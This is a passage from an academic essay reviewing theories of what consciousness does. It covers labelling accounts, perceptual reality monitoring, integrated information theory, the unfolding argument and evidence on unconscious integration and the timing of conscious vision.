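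Dessalles and Zalla anticipate the suggestion that selection favoured the neural states and that experience merely came with them. They respond by comparing experience to birdsong. A songbird needs a vocal organ to sing, but biologists treat the song as the adaptation because the bird uses it to defend its territory, and they can judge the organ only by how well the bird sings. Similarly, they argue, we can tell that the neural states are well designed only by looking at the experiences they produce. This seems wrong, because researchers can measure how well an animal distinguishes two colours, and how different its neural responses to them are, without knowing what either colour looks like to the animal.

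Some philosophers accept quality-space theory, which Michel explains in *The perceptual reality monitoring theory*. It holds that red and green feel different because people can tell them apart, rather than the other way round. On this view, experience has to match people's ability to tell colours apart, so the match is no evidence that experience helps them do it.

The philosopher David Rosenthal, who developed a version of this theory, also thinks that qualities such as redness can occur in perception without being conscious. In *Qualities and Consciousness*, he admits that most people now hold the opposite view. Marvan agrees that there are unconscious qualities, and thinks they drive behaviour and enable people to tell things apart. If Rosenthal and Marvan are right, a set of bound qualities could label a situation without anyone experiencing those qualities. Byrne, in *Rosenthal on Mental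 Qualities*, denies that there are any mental qualities as Rosenthal conceives of them. But the objection to Dessalles and Zalla requires only neural states with the same pattern of similarities, so it holds even if Byrne is right.

In *The Evolution of Consciousness*, Bidner and Francois argue that the brain produces experience from information it already has, so it could use that information directly. A Venus flytrap, for example, would not catch more flies if it saw red every time it missed one. They nevertheless call experience "merely a label" for a person's own brain activities. They think this label evolved because it is useful to other people, who can use what they learn of someone's inner life to judge whether to trust her. But any internal state that reliably accompanied trustworthiness, and that others could detect, would work just as well, whether or not it felt like anything.

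### Modules and blindsight

Dessalles and Zalla's theory deals with complex unconscious processing better than Edelman's does. In their theory, labels attach only to the outputs of modules, so the steps inside a module stay unconscious however complicated they are.

Modules also have to tell things apart and bind them. To parse a new sentence, for example, the brain has to connect each verb with the right noun. If it can do this without experience, Dessalles and Zalla need to explain why the output is different. They could answer that the stages inside a module only have to work with each other, while many other systems use the output and have to identify it. That is plausible, but it mainly explains why outputs are access-conscious, not why they also come with experience.

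Blindsight is a more direct test. Dessalles and Zalla use it to show that brain damage can remove experience from one sense and leave the others intact. But if the patients experience nothing in the blind field, their correct guesses mean that they distinguish stimuli that don't look different to them, which Dessalles and Zalla suggest does not happen.

A defender can say that the patients' brains distinguish stimuli without labelling them for general use. A 2008 experiment by Navid Persaud and Alan Cowey supports this. They asked the patient GY to name the time interval in which a stimulus had *not* appeared. When the stimulus was in his blind field, he named the interval in which it had appeared more often than chance would predict. The stimulus influenced his answer, but he couldn't use it as instructed. In a later experiment, his bets suggested that he was also worse at judging whether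 his answers about the blind field were right.

Phillips and Brown's *In Consciousness We Trust*, a review of Hakwan Lau's 2022 book of the same name, points out that GY may have had weak experiences in these experiments too. A weak signal might also explain why he could not follow the instruction. So blindsight is at best evidence that the brain can distinguish stimuli without experience, not that an unconscious label could do everything Dessalles and Zalla want labels to do. But their argument from vowels and colours is about telling things apart, so it is weaker if people can do that unconsciously.

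### Marking the present

The psychologist Richard Gregory suggested that experience labels what is happening now. In *Brainy mind* (1998), he estimated that perception may be 90% memory. As evidence of how much the brain contributes, he noted that about 80% of the fibres reaching a relay station between the eyes and the cortex come from the cortex, and only about 20% from the eyes. A brain that relies this much on stored knowledge needs some way to separate the present from what it remembers or expects. For example, someone crossing a road has to know that the traffic light is red now, not just that it was red a minute ago.

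Gregory proposed that vivid qualities flag the present. He invited readers to look hard at a red tie, then close their eyes and imagine it. The imagined red is much dimmer. On this view, the label is the vividness of the red rather than the redness itself, and the systems that guide behaviour respond to that vividness.

Gregory supported the idea with the case of S, a man with an extraordinary memory whom the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria studied. S imagined things so vividly that he confused imagined traffic lights with real ones. He was also often late, because he would look at a clock and go on seeing the hands in the same position. Gregory would expect this if memories carried the flag by mistake, though S was unusual in many other ways.

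Dreams fit the labelling idea less well, since they can be vivid with no stimulus present. Gregory replied that the present moment doesn't matter to someone who is asleep and not acting on the world. That explains why labelling a dream as present does little harm, but not why the brain would do it. He had a better answer for memories of embarrassment, which can feel vivid years later. Remembering the event can make a person blush again, so the feeling reflects a signal the body is sending now.

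An unconscious flag might mark the present just as well. The brain only needs to register that a signal is currently arriving from the senses. When D.F. posts a card through a slot, her hand uses the slot's present angle without her experiencing that angle. Gregory could answer that the pathway guiding her hand stores few memories, so it has little to confuse with the present. He would then need to show that a system with a rich memory can only mark the present by making it vivid. He called his own proposal a speculation, and accepted that one can imagine robots functioning well without vivid experience.

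### Did it happen, or did I imagine it?

People also have to label memories. Someone on her way to work may try to work out whether she locked the door or only thought about it, which psychologists call source monitoring. According to research by Marcia Johnson and colleagues, which Dessalles and Zalla use to support their theory, people rely partly on how a memory seems to them. If she remembers the sound of the key and the cold of the handle, she will probably conclude that she locked the door. Without such details, the information seems like something she merely knows or believes.

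These details can mislead people. In 1988 Aurora Suengas and Johnson found that memories of real and imagined events become more alike when people remember the emotions of an imagined event or remember a real event unclearly. Some patients with amnesia badly confuse real and imagined events and sincerely report things that never happened.

Colleen Kelley and Larry Jacoby argued in 1993 that people infer where a memory came from, using cues such as how vivid it is and how easily it comes to mind. This judgement, called source monitoring, is usually quick and automatic. Because a memory has no mark that identifies it as real, its label is more like a clue to its source than proof of it.

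There is a stronger case that experience plays a role in source monitoring (telling real memories from imagined ones) than in telling vowels apart, because people can describe the details they rely on. Still, the brain activity that makes a memory vivid could influence the judgement directly, without the experience playing a part. People with aphantasia, who report having no mental images, are a possible test. Some do well on tasks that require holding visual information in mind, so they may be using visual detail that they don't experience. But Phillips and Brown note that they might instead rely on a conscious sense of where things are. A better test for source monitoring would be whether people can tell real memories from imagined ones using details they don't experience.

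### Which signals reflect the world?

Lau's theory of perceptual reality monitoring extends this idea to perception as it happens. Cells that respond to faces sometimes fire just as strongly when no face is present. Visual areas also become active when people remember an object or expect to see one. Lau proposes that a mechanism in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, checks whether activity in sensory areas reflects the outside world. According to Michel, this mechanism probably combines clues such as how far the activity rises above the usual noise, how predictable it is and whether the person can change it at will.

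Michel compares the mechanism's output to a pointer in a computer program, which gives the address where information is stored without copying the information. If activity for a red dot is at address 101, the monitor might produce something like "101 reflects the world as it is right now". The systems that form beliefs can then look up address 101, and the person becomes strongly inclined to believe that there is a red dot in front of her. The inclination persists even if she knows better, which is why illusions still look convincing to people who understand them.

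This offers a way around Dessalles and Zalla's problem with headers. The label can refer back to the place where the details are, so it does not have to travel with the information through every stage of processing. Some preliminary evidence suggests that the prefrontal cortex uses something like pointers. The theory also allows for complex unconscious processing. For example, the monitor has no direct connection to the cells that carry signals out of the eye, so it cannot make their activity conscious. The same may be true of the intermediate steps of parsing.

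Lau has an unusual explanation of blindsight. Suppose that before a patient's injury, the background noise in her visual system averages 10 units of activity, and the monitor accepts only signals above 20. After the injury, the noise falls to 2, and a flash of light produces 8. The flash stands out clearly from the noise, so she can guess where it was. But if the monitor has not adjusted to the lower noise, it still accepts only signals above 20, so it treats the flash as unreal.

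Lau's view is close to Phillips's view that patients have faint experiences but are too cautious to report them. Both explain blindsight by a standard that is too strict. Lau thinks this standard determines what the patient experiences, while Phillips thinks it determines what she is willing to say she sees, but her answers could be the same in either case.

Other evidence has the same weakness. When cells in the visual cortex are more excitable just before a stimulus, people more often report seeing things that aren't there. They also rate real stimuli as more visible, but don't identify them more accurately. The monitor may be labelling extra noise as a real signal, or people may be more willing to report seeing something.

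Images that disappear are more persuasive, because a change in caution doesn't easily explain them. When experimenters use a special contact lens to keep an image still on the retina, it usually fades from view. Real objects don't move with our eyes, which could explain why the monitor would reject the signal. A bright yellow disc can also vanish when a grid of blue crosses rotates behind it, perhaps because it resembles the effect of a damaged spot on the retina. Michel cites a review that found the fading cannot be fully explained by visual cells getting used to an unchanging image. But these results don't show that a single monitor in the prefrontal cortex is responsible.

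Phillips and Brown also find it unclear whether the monitor labels the activity of single cells, of large groups of cells or of a whole series of processing stages. They ask how animals without a prefrontal cortex deal with noise, since their sensory systems are presumably just as noisy. If those animals filter it out unconsciously, an unconscious label is enough, but if their filter makes them conscious, the human version is not necessary for consciousness.

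Lau and Michel hold that a perception becomes conscious because the monitor labels it as real, and that nobody has to experience the label itself. Michel suggests that a robot with such a monitor is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would look like. Phillips and Brown reply that it is easy to conceive of a "zombie", a being with the same monitor and no experience. If a zombie is possible, the labelling works equally well without experience. Lau can avoid this conclusion only by holding that experience consists of perceptions being labelled as real, and evidence that brains monitor their signals is not enough to establish that.

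### Feelings as a common currency

Dessalles and Zalla's evaluative labels are similar to an idea that the physiologist Michel Cabanac developed in the 1980s and 1990s. An animal often has to choose between very different things, such as food and warmth. Cabanac thought that it compares them by how good or bad they feel, much as people compare bread and shoes by price. The feelings label value, and the systems that choose what to do next use those labels.

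A common scale could make choices more efficient. Ten goods form 45 pairs, so an animal that compared each pair separately would need 45 exchange rates. With a common scale, it needs only ten values. Cabanac and a colleague tested whether rats behave as though they have such a scale. They gave thirsty rats a drink at the end of a tunnel and varied the temperature of the tunnel and the sweetness of the drink. The rats drank gradually more as the tunnel got warmer and as the drink got sweeter. The researchers could predict how much a rat would drink at a new combination of temperature and sweetness.

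These results suggest that rats weigh one thing against another, but not that the weighing involves feelings. Brown and Birch (2025), in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?*, discuss similar behaviour in a worm with 302 neurons. The worm is more likely to cross a harmful barrier of copper or fructose if the food on the other side smells stronger, the barrier is weaker or the worm has not eaten for a few hours. In some cases the choice requires only three neurons. Two detect the smell and the barrier, and the third in effect adds up the signals for and against going forward. Brembs argues that the choice comes down to a single connection through which one neuron suppresses another.

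Brown and Birch do not rule out that the worm has feelings, but its behaviour can be explained without them. They take the case for feelings in bees more seriously. In one experiment, bees chose between hot feeders with very sweet food and cooler feeders with less sweet food. They had to decide where to land before feeling the heat or tasting the food, so they must have used memory. But Brown and Birch list several mechanisms that could produce such choices. A bee might compare how good or bad it expects each feeder to feel, or it might follow a habit learned from an unconscious reward signal.

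Feelings can also make it harder to choose well. Someone deciding whether to have an operation may think more clearly if she knows about the problem only from a scan than if she is in severe pain. Experiments have found that pain makes people worse at telling tones apart and remembering letter sequences. It also makes them take more risks and put too much weight on stopping their current pain. In a separate commentary, Brown doubts that even humans have a common currency of feelings, and suggests that pain works by capturing attention. Fitch and colleagues present Brown and Birch as supporters of the common currency, but Brown and Birch are more cautious in their article.

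Pain could still be useful if it produces quick decisions when an animal has no time to deliberate. Brown and Birch suggest that it may drive a coordinated response of the whole animal, faster than reasoning and more flexible than a reflex. To test whether the feeling is necessary, researchers would need to compare people's choices with and without it while keeping the value of each option the same. Brown and Birch do not know of anyone who has tried this. The test would be difficult because researchers disagree about whether unconscious feelings exist. If unconscious feelings don't exist, the right comparison is with an unconscious reward signal, which could represent the value of food and warmth on the same scale without being felt.

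## Can consciousness be what integrates information?

Labelling a situation already requires the brain to combine features. Many theorists think that combining information is the main function of consciousness, or even what consciousness is. Defenders of these integration accounts have to specify which integration they mean, because the brain combines information at every stage. It has to pool signals from several patches of the retina even to detect the tilt of a line.

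*Information integration without awareness* (Mudrik, Faivre and Koch, 2014) distinguishes three claims: that experience requires integration, that some kinds of integration require experience, and that the two are the same thing. Experience may do nothing useful if it merely requires integration. But if people can integrate some information only when they experience it, then experience, or something that comes with it, has a function.

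### Edelman: signals between maps

In *The Remembered Present* (1989), Edelman starts from the brain's many maps, sheets of neurons that each register a different feature of a scene, such as colour or movement. Connections run in both directions between the maps, and each map continually adjusts to signals from the others, without any single map collecting all the results. Edelman called this exchange re-entry.

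In Edelman's theory, as Dessalles and Zalla explain it, experience requires more than re-entry between perceptual maps. The brain must also compare what it perceives with memory, and the cortex must exchange signals with evolutionarily older areas that register value, such as the hypothalamus and brain stem. An animal that hears a twig snap can then connect the sound with the attack that followed it last time.

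Dessalles and Zalla's complaint that the theory leaves complex unconscious processes unexplained is partly unfair. Edelman can accept that the brain sorts sounds or shapes unconsciously, as long as it does not connect the result with memory and value. But unconscious processes seem to use memory too, as when the word "axle" leads a listener to hear an unclear word as "wheel". She does not experience how her knowledge determines what she hears, so Edelman has to explain how this interaction between memory and perception differs from a conscious one.

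Edelman and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi gave a better answer in 1998. They proposed that experience depends on a single, constantly changing cluster of neurons, mainly in the cortex and thalamus, that interact more strongly with each other than with the rest of the brain. On their account, any processing outside this "dynamic core" is unconscious, however complex. They thought that practised routines run through separate loops between the cortex and deeper structures, and that these loops have little contact with the core while the routines run. This fits skilled typists, who are conscious of the word but not of choosing a finger. The proposal explains where complex unconscious processing happens, but not why the neurons in the core produce experience.

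Recordings from the primary visual cortex give re-entry some support. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes an increase in activity there about 100 milliseconds after a visible figure appears, apparently because higher areas send signals back. The increase does not occur when a mask hides the figure or when the subject is under anaesthesia. The link with value has less support. Mudrik and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned to associate hidden symbols with rewards or punishments. Value systems can therefore use information about a stimulus that the person does not see, although people did see the rewards and punishments.

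### Global workspace theory: one content for every system

The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain contains many specialised processors, which work unconsciously and in parallel but cannot easily use each other's results. These results compete for access to a shared "global workspace". When one wins, the workspace broadcasts it to all the processors, and it becomes conscious. For example, someone who consciously hears a phone number can dial it, repeat it, write it down or notice that it contains her birthday.

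Dehaene and his colleagues developed this into a theory about neurons. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness*, by Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, Dehaene describes a network of neurons with long connections, spread over the parietal and prefrontal cortex. When a stimulus is strong enough and the person attends to it, activity in this network increases abruptly, a change he calls ignition. The network then keeps the information active and sends it to distant areas, including those that control speech.

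Dehaene gives several reasons why information may fail to reach the workspace. Some of it, perhaps including a speaker's knowledge of grammar, exists only in the connections between neurons, so there is no activity to broadcast. Some is only implicit in the neurons' firing, as a face is implicit in the retina's measurements of light. Some brain areas have no suitable connection to the workspace. A stimulus may also produce too little activity, as a masked digit does, or produce plenty but not attract attention, as can happen with the noise of a pneumatic drill. If someone first notices the drill at noon, Dehaene's view implies that she did not experience the noise earlier, but Block thinks she did.

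None of these reasons concerns how complex a process is, so workspace theory has no difficulty with the unconscious parsing of speech. The harder problem is that being available to many systems is almost exactly what Block means by access consciousness. Broadcasting is clearly useful, but unless experience consists of broadcasting, this does not show that experience is useful. Dehaene intends the theory to cover what people experience as well as what they can report, so he needs to claim that experience consists of broadcasting.

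*On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (Albantakis, 2025) cites an argument that two neurons connected to a small workspace would meet workspace theory's functional conditions for consciousness. Workspace theorists generally deny that such a network is conscious, so they need to say what it lacks.

Experiments have also contradicted some of Dehaene's predictions. In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of two theories of consciousness, designed with help from supporters of both. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people as they looked at clearly visible pictures. Workspace theory predicted a second ignition when a picture disappeared, because what people experience changes at that moment, but the researchers generally did not find one. The prefrontal cortex also carried little information about some features of the pictures. The theory could survive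 if changes in experience do not always produce an ignition, but it would then be harder to test.

### Morsella: competition for the muscles

The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella argued in 2005 that most integration does not need consciousness. He pointed out that people experience some conflicts in the brain but not others. Someone carrying a hot plate feels an urge to drop it while trying to hold on, and a swimmer under water feels an urge to breathe in. But when a ventriloquist speaks and a dummy's mouth moves, the audience hears the dummy talking. Their brains have resolved a conflict between sight and hearing that they never experienced.

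Morsella's explanation is that the plate and the held breath involve the skeletal muscles, which people can move at will. Different systems favour incompatible movements, and a person can make only one of them. He thinks these systems can influence each other's plans only through conscious states. Parsing a sentence creates no such competition, so it can stay unconscious however many steps it takes. The theory also explains why people are usually not conscious of breathing but become conscious of the urge to breathe when they hold their breath.

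In 2009 Morsella and colleagues asked people to keep still while intending to make movements. They reported stronger changes in what they felt when the intended movements were incompatible than when they were compatible. This suggests that people experience conflicts over their muscles, but not that they need the experience to resolve them.

The experiments with masked numbers suggest that systems in the brain don't always need consciousness to resolve a conflict, since the brain can begin to prepare a response with the wrong hand and then correct it without the person seeing the number that caused the conflict. A defender of Morsella's view could say that both responses come from one system, because the volunteer learned a single rule for both hands. Morsella would then need a way to count systems that doesn't depend on whether people experience the conflict.

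People also have experiences when nothing competes for their muscles, such as when they look at a clear sky. They dream vividly while most of their muscles are paralysed. Morsella can reply that consciousness, like a smoke alarm, runs continuously but is useful only some of the time. That would explain why people experience the sky, but it weakens his argument from the pattern of conflicts, since experience would no longer be a sign that systems are competing.

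### Can people integrate what they don't perceive?

Baars wrote in 2002 that people need consciousness to integrate information from several senses. In Morsella's ventriloquist example, the audience consciously sees the dummy and hears the voice but combines them unconsciously. This seems to contradict Baars's claim, but to test it more strictly, experimenters have to hide the stimuli from awareness as well.

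Faivre, Mudrik and colleagues (2014), in *Multisensory Integration in Complete Unawareness*, paired a written digit that people did not consciously see with a spoken digit that they did not consciously hear. The relation between the two digits affected people's later responses, but only if they had first practised the task consciously.

In *Information integration without awareness*, Mudrik and colleagues propose that consciousness is needed only for integration over larger "windows". A window can be a distance in space, an interval in time or a difference in meaning. People may also need consciousness to combine things in new ways, though they can sometimes repeat the combination unconsciously. Workspace theory suggests a mechanism in which feedback between brain areas keeps a consciously perceived signal active. An unseen signal fades, and may be gone before the brain can combine it with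 something later or further away.

Faivre and Koch, in *Temporal structure coding with and without awareness*, found such a limit for movement. Their volunteers' brains could register the direction in which hidden dots seemed to move if the movement took about 100 milliseconds, and whether a hidden figure made of moving dots walked like a man or a woman if the sequence lasted about a second. With longer sequences, they could register neither unless the dots were visible. Mudrik and colleagues also cite a study in which hidden chess positions affected expert players but not beginners, a result they would expect if unconscious integration relies on familiar patterns.

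*Windows of Integration Hypothesis Revisited* (Hirschhorn, Kahane and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the newer experiments. Most evidence for unconscious integration of meaning concerned two or three items with a simple relation, such as "pear" and "orange". Studies of integration across space generally found it occurred unconsciously when the stimuli covered less than about 3 degrees of the visual field, roughly two thumbs' width at arm's length, but disagreed about larger areas. Results for integration across time were less consistent, with one study finding it across 1.3 seconds and another across 3.3 seconds, while others found none across a tenth of a second.

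Hirschhorn and colleagues suggest that unconscious integration can cover a long interval when the meaning is simple. That is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because a supporter can explain an unexpected result in one window by a difference in another. Researchers have not agreed on a measure of distance in meaning, and very few experiments vary the size of a window. In their review, Hirschhorn and colleagues also accept the original researchers' interpretations without checking how reliable the original statistics are.

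#### Objects that don't belong

A scene is a good test of integration because the brain has to identify an object and its surroundings and relate the two. In 2011 Liad Mudrik and colleagues used continuous flash suppression to hide photographs, some of which contained an object that did not belong, such as a watermelon in a basketball game. According to *Integration Without Awareness*, the photographs with out-of-place objects became visible sooner than ordinary ones, as though the brain had detected the mismatch before the person saw anything.

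In *Differential processing of invisible congruent and incongruent scenes*, Mudrik and Koch reported a similar effect with masking. People briefly saw a picture and judged whether the object in it made sense. They took longer if a hidden picture had just shown something odd, such as a man pouring coffee into a roll of toilet paper.

Neither result has held up. In 2016 Pieter Moors and colleagues repeated the experiment that used flashing patterns and found no conclusive evidence that unseen mismatches had any effect. In 2018 Natalie Biderman and Mudrik could not reproduce the masking result, and their data favoured the absence of unconscious integration. Hirschhorn's review, which Mudrik co-wrote, now lists relating an object to its scene among the things that require awareness.

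Even before these failures, Mudrik and colleagues had suggested a simpler explanation. The brain might recognise the basketball game and then struggle to identify a green object in it, without working out that the object was a watermelon. This difficulty with one part of the scene could be mistaken for integration of the whole scene.

Biderman and Mudrik did find an effect when people saw the pictures briefly but consciously. Odd scenes took longer to process even when people did not notice anything odd. As with speech, the brain can apparently combine information without the person experiencing this, provided that they consciously perceive the material.

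#### Triangles that aren't there

If someone cuts a wedge out of each of three discs and turns the gaps to face each other, people see a bright triangle between them, with edges that do not exist. The brain has to combine information from the three discs to produce this illusion, called a Kanizsa triangle.

Banica and Schwarzkopf (2016), in *Induction of Kanizsa Contours Requires Awareness of the Inducing Context*, tested whether people still see such shapes when they are unaware of the discs. In one experiment, 17 people judged which way a triangle pointed. When a mask hid the discs, they could not judge the illusory triangle. They could still judge a real triangle slightly brighter than its background, so the mask did not simply hide all faint edges. In a second experiment, five trained observers looked at patterns that flickered too fast to see, so the researchers could show them for half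 a second. Again, the observers did not seem to perceive an illusory shape.

*Perceptual Grouping without Awareness* reports that Kanizsa triangles hidden by flashing patterns become visible sooner than similar discs that form no triangle. Banica and Schwarzkopf object that such experiments do not test whether people perceive the illusory edges. Their own test does, but perceiving an edge is a conscious experience, so the test could miss unconscious grouping of the discs that produces no visible edge.

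These experiments moderately support the idea of limited windows, but like most experiments with hidden stimuli, they do not separate the effects of experience from those of signal strength. Successful cases of unconscious integration also do not prove that consciousness is useless for integration. Mudrik and colleagues compare that inference to concluding that legs have nothing to do with movement because animals without legs can move.

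### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT), which Tononi introduced in 2004, makes the much stronger claim that experience is integrated causal structure. Tononi starts from features that he thinks every experience has, such as unity, and asks what a physical system must be like to have them. He concludes that the system's parts must affect each other in a way that doesn't reduce to the effects of separate parts.

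The theory measures this with a quantity called Φ ("phi"). To calculate it, researchers work out how much a system's present state determines about its past and future. They then replace the signals from one part of the system to another with random noise and measure what is lost. They repeat this for every way of dividing the system, and Φ is based on the division that makes the least difference.

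Suppose that units A and B can each be on or off, and each copies the other at every step. The present state completely determines the next one. If noise replaces the signal from A to B, B is equally likely to be on or off next, so one bit of information is lost. Replacing the signal from B to A also loses one bit, so the pair is integrated. If the connection from B to A is removed, there is no signal in that direction for noise to replace. Dividing the system that way then loses no information, so Φ is zero. The full theory measures the loss in a more complicated way, but any system without feedback has a Φ of zero for this reason, however many units it has.

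In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch accept that a complicated system without feedback would experience nothing, no matter what it could do. This view separates complexity from consciousness more sharply than any other integration account. It also helps explain why the cerebellum seems to contribute nothing to experience. As Albantakis notes, the cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but its wiring is mostly modular and runs in one direction.

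Most of the brain has feedback, however, so IIT needs another explanation for processes such as parsing. It holds that a person's experience belongs only to her "main complex", the part of the brain with the highest Φ. A smaller system outside it could integrate information without contributing to her experience. But if that system's Φ is above zero, it has a slight experience of its own, which she cannot report. On this view, the system that parses sentences might be minimally conscious even though the listener is not conscious of how she parses them, and nobody knows how to check whether it is.

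The evidence for IIT comes mainly from approximate measures of integration, since Φ is impractical to calculate for anything but very small networks. Doerig and colleagues note that one such measure is low in coma, intermediate in patients with minimal consciousness and high in people who are awake. But a brain that integrates more information also generally works better, so this pattern fits other theories too. The Cogitate experiment contradicted IIT's prediction that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as people saw a picture.

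Φ itself also has problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed in 2014 that some very simple grids of logic gates can have an arbitrarily high Φ, and Tononi agreed. According to IIT, a large enough grid would be more conscious than a person. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Φ can also change suddenly. In one network of four units, an arbitrarily small change in one unit's reliability reduced Φ from 1.13 bits to 0.33, although the causal structure that IIT identifies with the content of experience changed by only 0.02%.

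### Why evolution might favour integration

IIT supports a version of the claim that consciousness is efficient. If feedback lets an animal do more with the same number of neurons, natural selection should favour integrated brains, which are conscious according to IIT. Albantakis, Hintze and colleagues (2014) used simulated creatures to test the claim about selection in *Evolution of Integrated Causal Structures in Animats*.

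The creatures had to catch some falling blocks and avoid others, depending on their size. Each had two sensors, two motors and at most four hidden units. The sensors could not show a block's size and direction in a single step, so a creature had to store some of what it had sensed. Those that handled more of the 128 blocks correctly left more offspring, with random mutations. The researchers ran evolution 50 times on each task, with each run lasting 60,000 generations.

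| Task | Sizes to catch | Sizes to avoid | Average final score | Best score with integration | Best score without integration | Runs in which integration rose with score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 12 of 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 24 of 50 |
| 3 | 1 and 4 | 2 and 3 | 83% | 100% | 96.1% | 24 of 50 |
| 4 | 3 and 6 | 4 and 5 | 80% | 97.7% | 89.8% | 33 of 50 |

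In Task 1, which needed the least memory, six of the 13 runs that ended with a perfect score produced an integrated creature. In Task 2, 16 of 22 did. In Task 4, which needed the most memory, every creature that scored above 90% was integrated. When the researchers disabled one sensor in Task 1, so that the creatures had to rely more on memory, integration rose with score in 36 runs instead of 12.

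Integration helps in these tasks because units that affect each other can store information for longer and perform functions together that none performs alone. It may also make later adaptation easier. In *Fitness and neural complexity of animats exposed to environmental change*, Albantakis and Tononi (2015) added new blocks that followed the same rule to a task that creatures had already mastered. Integrated creatures' scores fell less and recovered faster.

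But integration was not always an advantage. In one run of Task 1, a creature's descendants lost integration and their score rose sharply. The advantage in the harder tasks depended on the limit of four hidden units. Albantakis and colleagues accept that a creature with no integration could in principle solve any task if it had enough units and time. The simulations are therefore good evidence that integration can save units, but they provide no evidence that the creatures experienced anything.

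### The unfolding argument

Doerig and colleagues object to IIT by arguing that for any network with feedback, there is an unintegrated network without feedback that responds to every input in the same way. IIT implies that the first network is conscious and the second is not, but no experiment on their behaviour could tell them apart.

*Going in circles is the way forward* (2020) explains how to construct the copy for a network that runs for a limited time. Take a network of 100 units that runs for 50 steps. Build a separate layer of 100 units for each step, and connect each layer to the next just as the original units connect to each other. Signals that went round in a loop now move forward from layer to layer. The copy needs 100 × 50 = 5,000 units, or 5,100 if one counts the layer that holds the starting state. If every original unit sends a signal to every unit, including itself, the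 comparison looks like this:

| | With feedback | Copy without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 100 | 5,000 |
| Connections | 10,000 | 500,000 |
| Times that a unit is updated in one run | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Feedback saves units and connections, but it does not reduce the number of updates, because the original network uses each unit 50 times and the copy uses each unit once. If updates took all the energy, both networks would use the same amount. The copy would still take up more space and have 50 times as many connections to build or learn.

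A whole brain with feedback would be far smaller than a copy without it. If one step took ten milliseconds, a copy that worked for a 16-hour waking day would need 5.76 million layers, each as large as the brain. But Doerig and colleagues point out that their argument applies equally to a small part of the brain. They imagine a surgeon replacing a person's auditory areas with an implant that has no feedback but sends the same signals to the rest of the brain. The patient would still say that she hears rain and enjoys it.

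The copy is not always larger. He and colleagues describe two networks of four units. One has feedback and a Φ of 0.28 bits, and the other has no feedback and a Φ of zero. After two steps, both networks give the same output for the same input. Doerig and colleagues also note that networks without feedback can recognise images more efficiently than networks with it.

The objection to IIT has four premises. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements that rest on people's reports. Any network with feedback has an equivalent network without feedback. Experiments on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two. Scientists cannot assume that some kind of brain activity indicates consciousness, since that is what they want to find out. Doerig and colleagues conclude that if the network without feedback is conscious, IIT is false, and if supporters insist that it isn't, no experiment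 could prove them wrong.

They do not think the argument affects global workspace theory, because a network without feedback can also broadcast information. One layer can copy its contents to the next, and other systems can read them at any layer. But if a workspace theorist says that feedback itself is essential to experience, the argument applies to that version of the theory too.

### If only economy separates the two

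If IIT is right about which network is conscious, then no task requires consciousness, since a large enough unconscious copy could do the same task. Brains would have evolved feedback because it lets them do more with limited space and materials. Doerig and colleagues accept this explanation of feedback but think it counts against IIT. In their view, brains have feedback because they have to fit inside a skull, and consciousness merely happens to accompany feedback in humans.

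A supporter of IIT can answer that the theory identifies experience with the causal structure, so if the structure makes cognition more efficient, experience does too. This position is consistent, but the gain in efficiency is not evidence for it, because natural selection would favour feedback for the same reason if IIT were false.

In reply to the unfolding argument, Albantakis says that consciousness depends on what a system is, not on what it does. She thinks researchers should test IIT on healthy adults, who know from their own case that they have experiences, and then apply the theory to other systems if it explains human experience well. The feedforward copy's reports would not count against IIT, because the copy would have no experiences to report. IIT also makes predictions about people, for example that changing the connections between neurons can change what someone experiences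 even if the neurons' activity stays the same.

Supporters can also challenge the premise about brain activity. Researchers could learn which brain measurements go with experience in people whose reports they trust, and then use those measurements in other cases. He and colleagues show that recording one internal unit can distinguish their two small networks, with odds of 20 to 1 within about 17 trials. But this reveals only which network has feedback, not which one has experiences.

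Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, reject the appeal to first-person experience. If a system could lose its experience without any change in its reports, they argue, then experience has no effect on reports, and nobody can trust what people say about their own experiences. They conclude that IIT makes experience an epiphenomenon and undermines itself, because it relies on such reports for its starting assumptions.

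That conclusion is too strong if experience is the causal structure. An ordinary person's causal structure produces her reports even though a different structure could have produced the same ones, just as a clock's mechanism moves its hands even though a different mechanism could show the same time. The patient with the implant is harder for IIT to explain. She would say that the rain sounds exactly as it did before the operation, but IIT implies that the tissue the surgeon removed contributed to her experience of the sound and that the implant does not.

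## Is conscious processing the cheap way or the costly way?

Feedback can reduce the number of neural units needed, but brains also need time, attention and energy. Someone who plans a route before setting off uses some of all three, and may arrive sooner as a result. Whether conscious processing is efficient therefore depends on which resource is measured, and on whether its use is measured over a single response or a whole task.

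### Is conscious vision too slow for action?

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Matthias Michel argue that conscious vision is slow, and that its slowness is a clue to its function. They reason that if a person responds to a stimulus before she experiences it, the experience can't have guided the response. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published their article with 34 commentaries in June 2026.

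Signals take about 50 milliseconds to travel from the eye to the primary visual cortex, and most researchers agree that people don't experience a stimulus until at least 120 milliseconds after it appears. Global workspace theorists think experience begins at about 350 milliseconds, while theorists who think experience needs only feedback within visual areas say it begins by 150 milliseconds.

Fleming and Michel therefore rely on "postdictive" effects, in which a later stimulus changes how people see an earlier one. Masking is the simplest example. If a mask that appears 70 milliseconds after a shape makes the shape invisible, people presumably had not experienced the shape before the mask appeared. Other effects occur over longer delays. For example, two parts of a straight line look misaligned if a rectangle appears between them, even 200 milliseconds later.

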